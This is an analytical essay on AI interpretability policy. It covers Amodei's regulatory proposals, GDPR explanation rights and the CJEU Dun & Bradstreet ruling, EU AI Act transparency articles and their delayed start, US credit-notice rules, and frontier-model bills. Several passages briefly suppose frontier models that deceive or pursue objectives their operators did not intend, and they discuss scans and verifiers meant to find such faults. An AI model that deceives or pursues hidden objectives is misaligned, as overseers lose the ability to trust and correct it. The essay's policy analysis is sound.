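A more serious weakness is that nothing in Amodei's light rules requires American companies to use their lead to wait for better interpretability tools. Export controls slow China's companies, but American companies would still be racing each other. To secure the delay, governments would need an agreement among the companies or a law that limits development, which is much closer to what Fairfax wanted than to a disclosure rule.

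American policy has not followed the chip proposal closely either. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the White House's 2025 Action Plan tightened enforcement of export controls but also promoted sales of other American technology. It warns that these sales might include Nvidia's H20 chips, which run trained models very well.

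Amodei's reason for not mandating scans is persuasive, because a legislature can't specify a test that nobody has invented. But a law could set how much evidence of safety a developer needs before release and let the developer choose the method. A company with a good scan would use it, and one without would need stronger evidence from testing. Amodei doesn't consider this option in his essay.

### Research money instead of rules

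People who want wider use of AI can treat opacity as an obstacle to remove:

1. Opacity makes AI hard to predict, so armies, banks and hospitals hold back from using it.
2. Research could make models more predictable, but companies won't pay for enough of it.
3. Regulation would slow companies down without making any model easier to understand.
4. Therefore the state should fund research rather than regulate.

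The White House's Action Plan calls for interpretability research because opacity limits the use of AI in national security, and it separately discourages burdensome regulation by the states. It doesn't say that this research can replace regulation.

The conservative American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and ARI both treated interpretability research as something the government should do whatever it decided about rules. AEI's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) called the White House plan's recommendations on interpretability modest given the risks and asked for a dedicated national effort. It cited a warning by researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that models trained for results may slip into reasoning that people can't read. ARI welcomed the research for national security reasons. It also praised the plan's support for independent evaluations, which it compared to the Food and Drug Administration's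 drug approvals, and objected to withholding federal money from states that regulate AI.

The third premise, that regulation does nothing for understanding, is doubtful, as Amodei's mortgage example suggests. Where the law requires an explanation, a company that can explain its model gains customers, and Anthropic hopes to sell to such industries. If legislators removed the requirement, companies would have less to gain from interpretability research. The example also weakens the claim that companies won't pay for this research, since they have good reason to fund work that opens a profitable market. They have less reason to fund work on rare failures or on problems that only the military has.

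A legislature that chooses research over rules also leaves people unprotected until the research succeeds. AEI pointed out that about a third of the plan's recommended actions had no lead agency and that the plan gave no timetable. AI Forge, the programme that followed, had announced no awards more than a year later. If opacity is dangerous in high-stakes uses, governments need something to rely on in the meantime, such as the tests the Commons committee recommended.

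### What a breakthrough or a lasting failure would change

The arguments for and against regulation would fare very differently in two scenarios. In the first, researchers invent a scan that reliably finds deception and other serious faults in any frontier model and lets people predict the model's behaviour in untested conditions. In the second, they still can't explain why a leading model gave a particular answer by 2035, the end of Amodei's range.

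| Argument | After a breakthrough | After a lasting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Limit development because nobody understands it | Loses its main premise; arguments from danger or ethics remain | Survives, and grows stronger if models become more powerful |
| Test outputs because reasons are hidden | Weaker as a priority, though testing is still useful | Survives |
| Don't mandate explanations because nobody can give them | Fails, apart from the cost of complying | Survives for general-purpose models |
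| Regulate lightly while the science catches up | Succeeds, and so expires | Fails, because there is nothing to wait for |
| Fund research rather than regulate | Research has paid off, but the case against rules is no stronger | Fails, unless the research has other benefits |

If a breakthrough in interpretability let companies scan their models cheaply, some opponents of regulation would lose the objection that a mandate would be impossible to meet, and a legislature could reasonably require the scan. Amodei seems to accept this, since he opposes such a mandate "at least at this stage".

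Testing is the only one of the five policies that would make sense whether interpretability succeeds or fails. Even with an excellent scan, a regulator would want to check its predictions against what models do, and without one the regulator would have little else to rely on. But testing wouldn't be sufficient. If interpretability kept failing, a government that feared deceptive models would still have to choose between accepting the risk and limiting development, and the state of interpretability wouldn't determine which was right.

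Partial success is more likely than complete success or failure, and it would be harder to use in an argument. A scan might find most faults in one company's models and few in another's. Anyone who opposes a mandate "at this stage" could then keep objecting for years, because neither R Street nor Amodei has said how good the tools would have to be for the objection to no longer apply. Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems could serve as a threshold if people outside the company defined "most", planted the faults and ran the test.

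## Which laws demand explanations, and does any demand knowledge of a model's internals?

European data protection law and American credit law entitle rejected applicants to some account of why a company turned them down. The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build or use high-risk systems. A company can usually comply by documenting its system or testing how it responds to different inputs, without knowing what happens inside the network. Laws and bills on frontier models mainly cover safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. The EU's AI Office, a regulator, has the broadest power to demand explanations, but legislators did not specify how deep those explanations must go.

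### A phone contract for €10 a month

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. Article 22 permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, and can also give their own view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention a right to an explanation. The European Parliament wanted to include one, but negotiators put the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" in recital 71, which can only guide how the article is interpreted.

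Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone subject to such a decision can ask the company for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that it did, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to tell CK about the logic involved, and the company went to court, claiming a trade secret. It lost in 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information she received suggested that she had very good credit, although the actual assessment had led the operator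 to refuse her. After the ruling, the company disclosed nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment, and CK went to court.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted the company to give CK the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it gave to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer. This disclosure would suit a points system of the kind Rudin recommends. With a neural network, the formula would have millions or billions of parameters, and CK could learn nothing from it.

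The CJEU did not adopt the list, but it held that Article 15 gives a person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result in her case. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in concise and intelligible terms. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet that standard. The court added that the complexity of the operations does not relieve the company of its duty, so a bank cannot answer an applicant by saying that its model is a black box.

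### What would satisfy the court

As one example of an acceptable answer, the judges said the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A company can produce this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, by rerunning its system with changed data. Suppose that EU law covered the refused loan applicant with $28,000 of income and $10,000 of debt. The bank could rerun her application with $7,000 of debt, then with an income of $33,000, and might find that either change would have led to approval. It could do this even with a rented model whose parameters it had never seen.

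The method is more reliable than a formula that imitates the model, because each answer comes from the model itself. But the bank chooses which changes to try. If it never tries a different address, neither the applicant nor a court will learn whether her address mattered. The judges did not hold that such an account is always enough, and they left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough for CK.

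They also did not discuss methods such as SHAP. But the words "actually applied" count against an explanation that is merely plausible. If a SHAP ranking omits a factor that decided the case, as Slack and colleagues showed it can, the bank has not described the procedure it applied. The same would be true if a language model's rationale for its own decision did not match its computation. A post-hoc explanation could therefore comply if it is accurate, and a careful bank would want evidence of its accuracy before sending it. In CK's case, the CJEU held that if the profile that led to her refusal differed from the one the company had described to her, the company must explain the difference.

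Article 22(4) makes accuracy even more important, since it generally forbids automated decisions based on race and other especially sensitive data. The legal test is what the decision was based on, and Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment suggested that a network can carry a signal associated with race without that signal determining the outcome. A bank would probably test this by changing the name on the application and comparing the results, so searching the network would provide useful extra evidence at most.

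A company that thinks an answer would reveal a trade secret must also give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The judges found that EU law rules out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. Authorities can also obtain all the information they need for their work, which could include a model's parameters. The Vienna court's questions used the term "black box" to mean an arrangement in which only the authority or court would see the protected data, rather than an opaque model.

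The GDPR right is limited because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The CJEU narrowed this loophole in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling. A credit score now counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The right may still not cover an applicant whose loan officer uses the score as one consideration among several.

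### Vendors, banks and applicants in the AI Act

The AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. If a software company sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Articles 13 and 14 cover the design of the system, and Article 86 covers what the bank owes the applicant.

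Article 13, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*, requires a high-risk system's operation to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use. *Recital 72* gives "opacity and complexity" as the reason for these requirements and says deployers should understand how the system works. But Article 13 requires only that deployers can interpret the output, which they can do without knowing what caused it.

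Suppose the system gives the applicant a score of 0.31. The instructions might state that about 31 of every 100 applicants with this score failed to repay, and that the score is unreliable for people who became self-employed within the past year. A loan officer could then interpret the score and use it appropriately without knowing why the model produced 0.31 rather than 0.12. On this reading, good documentation satisfies Article 13 for some systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, goes further and treats explainability techniques as a way to supply information that Article 13(3) lists. But that paragraph requires information for explaining outputs only "where applicable", so a system that cannot provide it may still comply.

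Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These supervisors must be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available". The word "available" means that a provider has to consider existing tools but does not have to invent new ones. A post-hoc tool would fit the wording well, and the provider would not have to prove that it reflects the network's internals.

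Oversight is weakest where the model is most opaque. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at Université Grenoble Alpes, argues in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that supervisors will struggle to question a system whose decision process nobody can understand. She thinks the requirements may push developers to study the problem. They might, but a provider could also choose a simpler model, which would serve a loan officer just as well.

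Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the text published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must provide the explanations even if a vendor built the system.

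Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of a system's output. It applies, for example, when a loan officer reads the score, looks at the applicant's payslips and then refuses her. The bank might explain that the score prompted a closer review and that the officer refused because her debts were too high for her income. The officer knows these elements of the decision without opening the model. The duty is harder to meet if the officer simply followed the score. "The score was low" would identify the main element, but it is hardly meaningful to someone who wants to contest the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. To provide such an explanation, the bank would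 need counterfactuals or reliable reason codes, and probably the vendor's help.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 has several exceptions. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded Issue 15*, a law firm's guide, lists safety components in critical infrastructure such as road traffic, water and electricity, and cases where EU or national law restricts the right. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The CJEU has found such a right in the GDPR for fully automated decisions, so Article 86 mainly helps people affected by decisions that involved a human. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, the uses for which the White House says it wants interpretability.

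### How the wording changed from 2021 to 2024

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act gave affected people no right to an explanation. The European Parliament added one to its version in 2023, and after negotiations between the Parliament, the Commission and member states, it became Article 86 of the final law. BEUC claims some of the credit. Before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, published an analysis questioning how much the right would add to the GDPR, but concluded that it could still be useful.

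The Parliament's proposed 2023 amendments to Article 13 came closer to a duty of interpretability. They would have required providers to use all available technical means, judged by the state of the art, to make a system's output interpretable to providers and users. Users were to know in general terms how the system worked, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected. A provider of a neural network would have struggled to rely on documentation alone, because it would have had to show that it had used the best available tools. The duty would have become stricter as those tools improved.

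The final Article 13 instead keeps the 2021 proposal's sentence almost unchanged, with "deployers" in place of "users". Even the Parliament's version would not necessarily have required research into internals. That would have depended on whether such research produced tools that counted as state of the art, and in 2023 it had produced few that a credit-scoring company could use.

The negotiators softened the Commission's text of Article 14. The proposal called for supervisors to "fully" understand a system's capacities and limitations, while the Act calls for them to "properly" understand the relevant ones. The proposal also called for them to consider the system's characteristics and the available interpretation tools when they read an output, but the Act mentions only the tools, as an example. These changes make the article easier to obey, since nobody fully understands the limitations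 of a large model.

### When the articles apply

The three articles were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 13 and 14 along with the rest of the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

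The amendment does not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The law firm bulletin *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. These would include the right to an explanation. An applicant who asked her bank for an explanation that month would have faced two obstacles.

1. **Classification.** Article 86 covers high-risk systems, but the section of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The bank could argue that its system was not yet high-risk in law.
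2. **Existing systems.** Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to the operators of a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the new date only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. "Operators" includes deployers such as banks.

On a literal reading, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since August 2026, but nobody can yet rely on it against a bank. Even after December 2027, a bank that keeps an older scoring system unchanged may not have to give an explanation. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, since legislators could have explicitly postponed Article 86 but did not. Until a court does so, the GDPR is the safer basis for an applicant's request.

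### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law on this point is much older than the AI Act and simpler. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A notice stating only that she fell short of the required score or the lender's internal standards is not enough.

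Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender must give its reasons but does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It could cite "length of employment" without saying whether the applicant's was too short. A European bank that gave this answer would probably breach the CJEU's ruling, because the applicant would learn little about the procedure. Regulation B does require the lender to identify the factors that actually mattered, and a lender that uses credit scoring must choose its reasons from the factors its system scored.

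The commentary accepts more than one method of choosing them. One is to compare the applicant with people who barely passed. Suppose that these people average 60 points for credit history, 40 for income and 30 for existing debt, while the applicant gets 35, 32 and 27. Her shortfalls are

60 − 35 = 25, 40 − 32 = 8, 30 − 27 = 3.

The lender would list credit history first and income second. This works with a scorecard because each factor has its own points. A neural network doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender must estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, and the notice is only as accurate as that estimate.

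The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, concluded in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that they cannot excuse a failure to do so on the ground that their technology is too opaque to understand. It warned that post-hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders would have to be able to validate them, which might not be possible with less interpretable models. This came closer than any of the European articles to a warning that using an uninterpretable model could be unlawful. A second circular, in 2023, dealt with lenders that ticked a reason on the bureau's sample form even though it did not accurately describe why they had refused the applicant.

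The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. It withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, including a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau generally prefers to withdraw even lawful guidance and reissue it only where necessary and where doing so would reduce the burden of compliance. In withdrawing the circulars, the bureau did not find that opaque models are allowed to produce inaccurate reasons.

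A circular is guidance, so its withdrawal left the statute and Regulation B in place, and lenders that use neural networks must still give applicants specific reasons. They no longer have an official statement of how the rule applies to opaque models. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court. A judge might find the reasoning of the 2022 circular persuasive but does not have to follow it. A lender can probably rely on a post-hoc method today, but an applicant's lawyer might show that the reasons it produced were wrong.

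The table sets out these duties.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What probably satisfies it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Company responsible for the data, to the person | An accurate account of the procedure, possibly a counterfactual | Applies now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Documentation, with explanation tools where applicable | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
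| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider builds tools for human supervisors | Documentation and available post-hoc tools | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | An account of the system's role and the main reasons | Since August 2026, with little practical effect before December 2027 |
| US credit law | Lender to applicant | Specific, accurate principal reasons, from any sound method | In force; the bureau withdrew its guidance on complex models in 2025 |

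### Regulators and frontier developers

All of these duties concern particular decisions. The Omnibus also added Article 75a(6), which covers AI systems supervised by the European Commission's AI Office rather than by a national authority. It allows the office to order operators to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". The office can also inspect premises, appoint independent experts and fine companies that disobey.

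The office can also impose daily penalties on a company that gives incorrect or incomplete explanations during an inspection it has ordered. These can reach 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a company with a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day.

This is the clearest duty in the EU texts to explain a system to someone with the expertise to question the answer. But a developer could hand over a model's parameters and still be unable to explain one of its outputs. The clause does not set a standard of understanding or require a company to find out what it does not know. Because the office can also fine companies for giving misleading information, a developer that does not know why its model did something would be wise to admit it.

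Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models to help show that they meet the Act's duties on such models, or they can comply another way. The code's list of possible safety measures includes emerging methods for making a model's chain of thought transparent. Those methods deal with written reasoning, so a signatory could adopt them without identifying any feature or circuit.

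Three American states have passed laws on frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both mainly require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A developer could meet these requirements with a plan based entirely on testing a model's behaviour. If it also uses interpretability tools, it can describe them in the plan.

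SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that published a claim to have ruled out deception after scanning a small part of its network might have to defend that claim. The law would not have applied to a16z's letter to Biden, because a16z is an investor, but it could apply to a similar assurance from a company that trains frontier models.

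### The "black box" bill in Congress

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, promoted a bill on foundation models by saying that consumers deserve more information about models "commonly described as a 'black box'", according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*. He gave rejected housing and loan applications as examples of what a biased model could cause. Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, sponsored the bill with him.

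The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, write disclosure rules for developers. The disclosures that FedScoop lists include:

- the sources of the training data, and how the developer governs that data;
- the model's purposes and unintended consequences;
- the computing power used in training;
- precautions for answers on sensitive matters such as health, hiring, finance and weapons.

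The bill would also require documents about testing before release, and would exempt fully open-source models. A developer could supply everything on the list and still not know why its model gave any particular answer. The disclosures would help with secrecy, which Rudin distinguishes from complexity as a kind of opacity. A refused borrower might learn that a model's training data contained few people like her, and so have reason to suspect an error, but she would not learn whether this caused her refusal. FedScoop's list is incomplete, so the bill could also contain a narrower duty.

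### The Great American AI Act and the bills split from it

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a much larger proposal on 4 June 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a 269-page discussion draft with titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The draft's binding duties would fall on "large frontier developers", meaning companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a frontier model. Analysts at the law firm DLA Piper thought these provisions drew on the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

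Trahan told Hendrix that she puts transparency reporting and audits first because other policies become possible "once you have visibility into these models". She meant the evidence that reports and audits give the government, whereas Amodei hopes to get visibility from a scan of a model's internals. An auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it described, and whether the results support its conclusions, without knowing how the model works.

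The sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that eleven bills containing most of the package had cleared the House Science Committee in July. Saxena later writes that the eleven were sent to the committees with jurisdiction and that only those assigned to the Science Committee cleared it, so the exact number is uncertain. None had reached the House floor.

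The safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It was before the Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He said the pieces could become a single bill and be eligible for a floor vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he had not yet seen a serious AI bill come to the floor, which suggests that Beyer's had not reached the floor either.

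Saxena lists the FRONTIER Act's main duties. Developers would have to publish information about their frontier models, have a plan for handling severe risks, report safety incidents, and let independent verification organisations review their work. None of these duties, as he describes them, requires a company to understand its model's internals. A short news account could omit a minor clause, but it would be unusual to leave out a general interpretability requirement, since few developers could meet one.

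The verification organisations could matter more to interpretability than the published plans. To check a company's claim about a feature it had found, a reviewer would need access to the model's parameters and activations, not just the ability to send it questions. Liccardo listed AI systems that pursue objectives their operators did not intend among the risks that concern him most. Reviewers could look inside a model for such objectives only if the terms of access allowed it.

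The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI, and Trahan gave housing, hiring, healthcare and credit as examples. A state could therefore require a bank to explain a refused loan. But it probably couldn't require developers to show some understanding of a model's internals before release, because that would regulate development.

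## Do policy texts confuse explanations for users with research on model internals?

Policy texts are more often vague about which of the two they mean than mistaken about the difference. They name explainability or interpretability as a goal without saying who should understand what, so a reader often can't tell whether they are calling for a clear letter to a refused borrower or for research into how a neural network works. Outright mistakes are easier to find in papers and articles about the law, where writers treat a duty to inform people as a duty to make models interpretable. The vague wording has helped at least one company delay giving a proper explanation, but it has also allowed funding to go to research on internals.

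### What the 2023 review found

The fullest study of the wording is still the one by Nannini and colleagues. They collected documents from 2018 onward from official EU, US and UK websites, using the latest version of each. They excluded texts in which "explanation" meant people justifying business conduct to one another. They list 32 strategies, reports, laws and draft laws (12 from the EU, 10 from the US and 10 from the UK) and 16 standards and technical guides, seven of them unpublished at the time. Three NIST texts appear in both groups.

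They first looked for common themes in the documents, including transparency and trustworthiness as well as explainability, and compared how the three governments treated them. Then they searched research on algorithms, human-computer interaction and ethics for places where the policies called for something researchers couldn't supply, or left out something researchers knew to matter. Their analysis was qualitative. They describe no codebook and don't count how often a word has each meaning, so another team might have grouped the same passages differently.

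They concluded that policies often rest on "coarse notions and requirements for explanations". They found that strategies call for explainability without saying who it is for or what purpose it serves. Even "end-users" is ambiguous, because it can mean the loan officer who works with a system or the applicant who receives the explanation. Policymakers also want explanations of a system's purpose and design, while researchers have concentrated on technical explanations, mostly for deep learning. But many organisations still rely on older kinds of machine learning. People who receive an explanation may also misread it or trust it too easily.

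Policy texts can use "interpretability" very loosely. The US Office of Management and Budget's 2020 guidance on regulating AI briefly mentions interpretability as an aid to oversight, but the measures it proposes are impact analysis, public consultation and risk assessment. These may be good ways to supervise a system, though none of them explains an output to a user or examines a network.

Nannini and colleagues suggest that the coarseness arises because governments treat explanations mainly as a tool for managing risk, and because researchers haven't agreed on what makes an explanation valid. Agencies also dropped detail over time. NIST's 2021 papers dealt carefully with the psychology of explanation, but its 2023 framework described the terms only in general, without describing methods or setting requirements for particular users.

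The study is weaker evidence on the narrower question of whether policymakers confuse user explanations with research on internals. Nannini and colleagues define explainability as the ability to communicate insight into the "inner functioning" of complex algorithms, which combines the two, and they don't assess mechanistic interpretability separately. They show that the texts are vague, which makes confusion easy but doesn't prove that the policymakers were confused. They also made a small error, swapping the numbers of NIST's two 2021 papers.

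Some of the documents have since been revised or withdrawn. The review covered two drafts of the AI Act but not the final text. It also covered a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order a company to disclose logs, documentation and datasets after a high-risk system allegedly harmed someone. The European Commission withdrew that proposal in October 2025, according to Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*.

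### Later readings of the European texts

Some people argued that the AI Act would require companies to replace black-box models with transparent ones, and others that explainable AI (XAI) techniques might be enough to comply. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), staff of the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, addressed this disagreement in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*. They concluded that the proposed Act neither required XAI nor banned black-box systems. It was meant to deal with opacity through documentation, other forms of transparency and human oversight.

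They illustrated this with software that monitors students during online exams. If the software flags a student for looking away from the screen, an invigilator who knows how often such flags are wrong can watch the recording and dismiss the flag without learning which computation produced it. The Commission had proposed the law, so its staff had some interest in presenting it as workable. But their reading still holds for the final Act, which adds a right to an explanation for some people but doesn't prescribe XAI.

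*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) explains why lawyers and computer scientists misunderstand each other. In EU law, transparency is a means to other ends, such as accountability and the protection of rights, whereas XAI researchers tend to treat it as an end and concentrate on the properties of the algorithm. A researcher can therefore be right that a system is opaque while a regulator is right that its supplier is sufficiently transparent.

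*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), an earlier study, had found more explainability in the draft. Sovrano and colleagues read several provisions together and derived two purposes for explanations. Explanations would help users operate a system correctly, and would help the provider and, later, the authorities check that it met the Act's requirements. Unlike a loan officer, an engineer checking compliance might well want to see inside the model. The distinction is useful, but it comes from combining articles, and a company could reasonably argue that documentation serves both purposes.

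The problem extends beyond Europe and America. *Global AI Governance in Healthcare* (2024), a comparison of several jurisdictions, found that most laws on AI mention transparency and explainability but define transparency differently. A British policy paper described transparency as giving relevant people appropriate information about a system. A bill in Brazil's Senate applied it to governance measures as well as systems. A hospital that published its committee's procedures might partly meet the Brazilian definition without telling a doctor anything about a diagnosis.

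### The definitions side by side

Governments often borrow their vocabulary from international bodies or from NIST. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, define terms in joint documents such as ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 vocabulary for AI, and ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 guide to testing AI systems. The table paraphrases their definitions.

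| Text | Word | Meaning | Would it cover mechanistic interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Explainability | A representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates | Yes |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Interpretability | What an output means, given the system's purpose | Not by itself |
| OECD AI Principles | Transparency and explainability, defined together | Meaningful information about AI systems, including plain information that helps affected people understand and challenge outputs | No, though its findings could supply some of the information |
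| ISO/IEC 22989 | Explainability | A system's ability to express the important factors behind its results so that people can understand them | Only if researchers turn what they find into such factors |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Explainability | How well people understand how a system reached a given result | Yes, where it accounts for that result |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 | Interpretability | How well people understand how the underlying technology works | Yes |

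Tripathy and Buckmann found that a signal associated with race passes through the middle layers of a language model judging mortgage applications. Their work would come under explainability in NIST's framework and under interpretability in the ISO/IEC testing guide. Under the OECD's principles, it would count for little until somebody turned it into information that an applicant could use. A ministry that promised to fund "interpretability" could spend the money on clearer letters to borrowers if it followed NIST, or on the search for circuits inside the model if it followed the testing guide.

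The OECD's text is the least demanding on opaque models. Since 2024 the OECD has asked for plain information about the factors and logic behind an output only where this is feasible and useful. A company could argue that providing this information isn't feasible for a large neural network. The other definitions only state what a word means, so they neither contain this exemption nor oblige anyone to supply an explanation.

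Attempts to clarify the vocabulary have added more definitions. In *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the AI Act, a system is interpretable if a person who can assign meanings to its outputs can correctly understand it. The review takes this definition from the EU's High-Level Expert Group, and it is close to NIST's. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) notes that people often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably and proposes new definitions to separate them. Under its definition of transparency, people without technical training must be able to understand a system's internal mechanisms. No large neural network could meet that standard, whereas under the AI Act a provider can satisfy much of the transparency duty with good instructions for use.

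*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a tool for grading governments, also mixes explanations for users with research on model internals. It scores a country's rules partly on whether they encourage or mandate "explainability methods" and partly on "Interpretability for Non-Experts", which covers lay users and affected communities. The item closest to research on internals, "model decomposition", appears under transparency instead. A country whose law demands accurate explanations but names no method might therefore score worse than one that mandates a poor method.

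### Duties that writers read into the law

Researchers often open a paper by citing a law that seems to require their work. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, wrote that governments worldwide are implementing policies that "mandate AI interpretability". They define interpretability as how easily a person can understand the logic inside a model, and sum it up in the question "How does the model function internally?" On that definition, their examples don't support the claim:

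- They write that the EU's AI Act obliges providers to make high-risk systems interpretable by users and affected people. Article 13 obliges providers to let deployers interpret the output. Affected people get an explanation from the deployer under Article 86, and neither article requires anyone to know how the model functions internally.
- They write that the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* establishes interpretability as a fundamental civil right. The *Blueprint* asked for notice and explanation, and it was non-binding.
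- They cite Canada's proposed AI law for its interpretability assessments. That bill had died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued, seven months before the white paper appeared.

They do describe Article 86 correctly elsewhere, as a right to clear and meaningful explanations, and they acknowledge that few regulations define a sufficient explanation. Their mistake comes from using one word for both a property of the model and a service to the applicant, rather than from ignorance of the texts. As a result, they treat a right to the service as a requirement for the property.

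Raconteur's business article *Beyond the Black Box* told companies that they must "dismantle the 'black box' or face exclusion from the European market" as a June 2026 deadline approached. The deadline was actually in August, and legislators later postponed it. No provision requires a company to dismantle a black box. The article was right that European law gives people a right to an explanation, but a bank can often meet the duty to explain by rerunning its model with changed data.

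Other writers overstate less. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) correctly says that the AI Act demands transparency, then calls XAI practically indispensable for companies. That is advice about good practice, which a bank using a neural network might be wise to follow but a bank using a short scorecard could ignore. Georgios Pavlidis calls explainability one of the fundamental principles underpinning the Act, while accepting that the exact techniques and requirements are still undetermined. His claim is defensible as a description of the Act's aims.

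Misreading the law can also lead researchers to prove the wrong thing impossible. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) analyses explanations with Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The basic idea is simple. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes exactly what a model f computes. If an explanation g is itself a program and is shorter than K(f), then

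g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

Otherwise g would be a program for f shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. An explanation short enough for a person to follow must therefore be wrong somewhere if the model is complex enough. The paper concludes that regulators couldn't enforce a demand for "full explainability" unless it specified an acceptable error.

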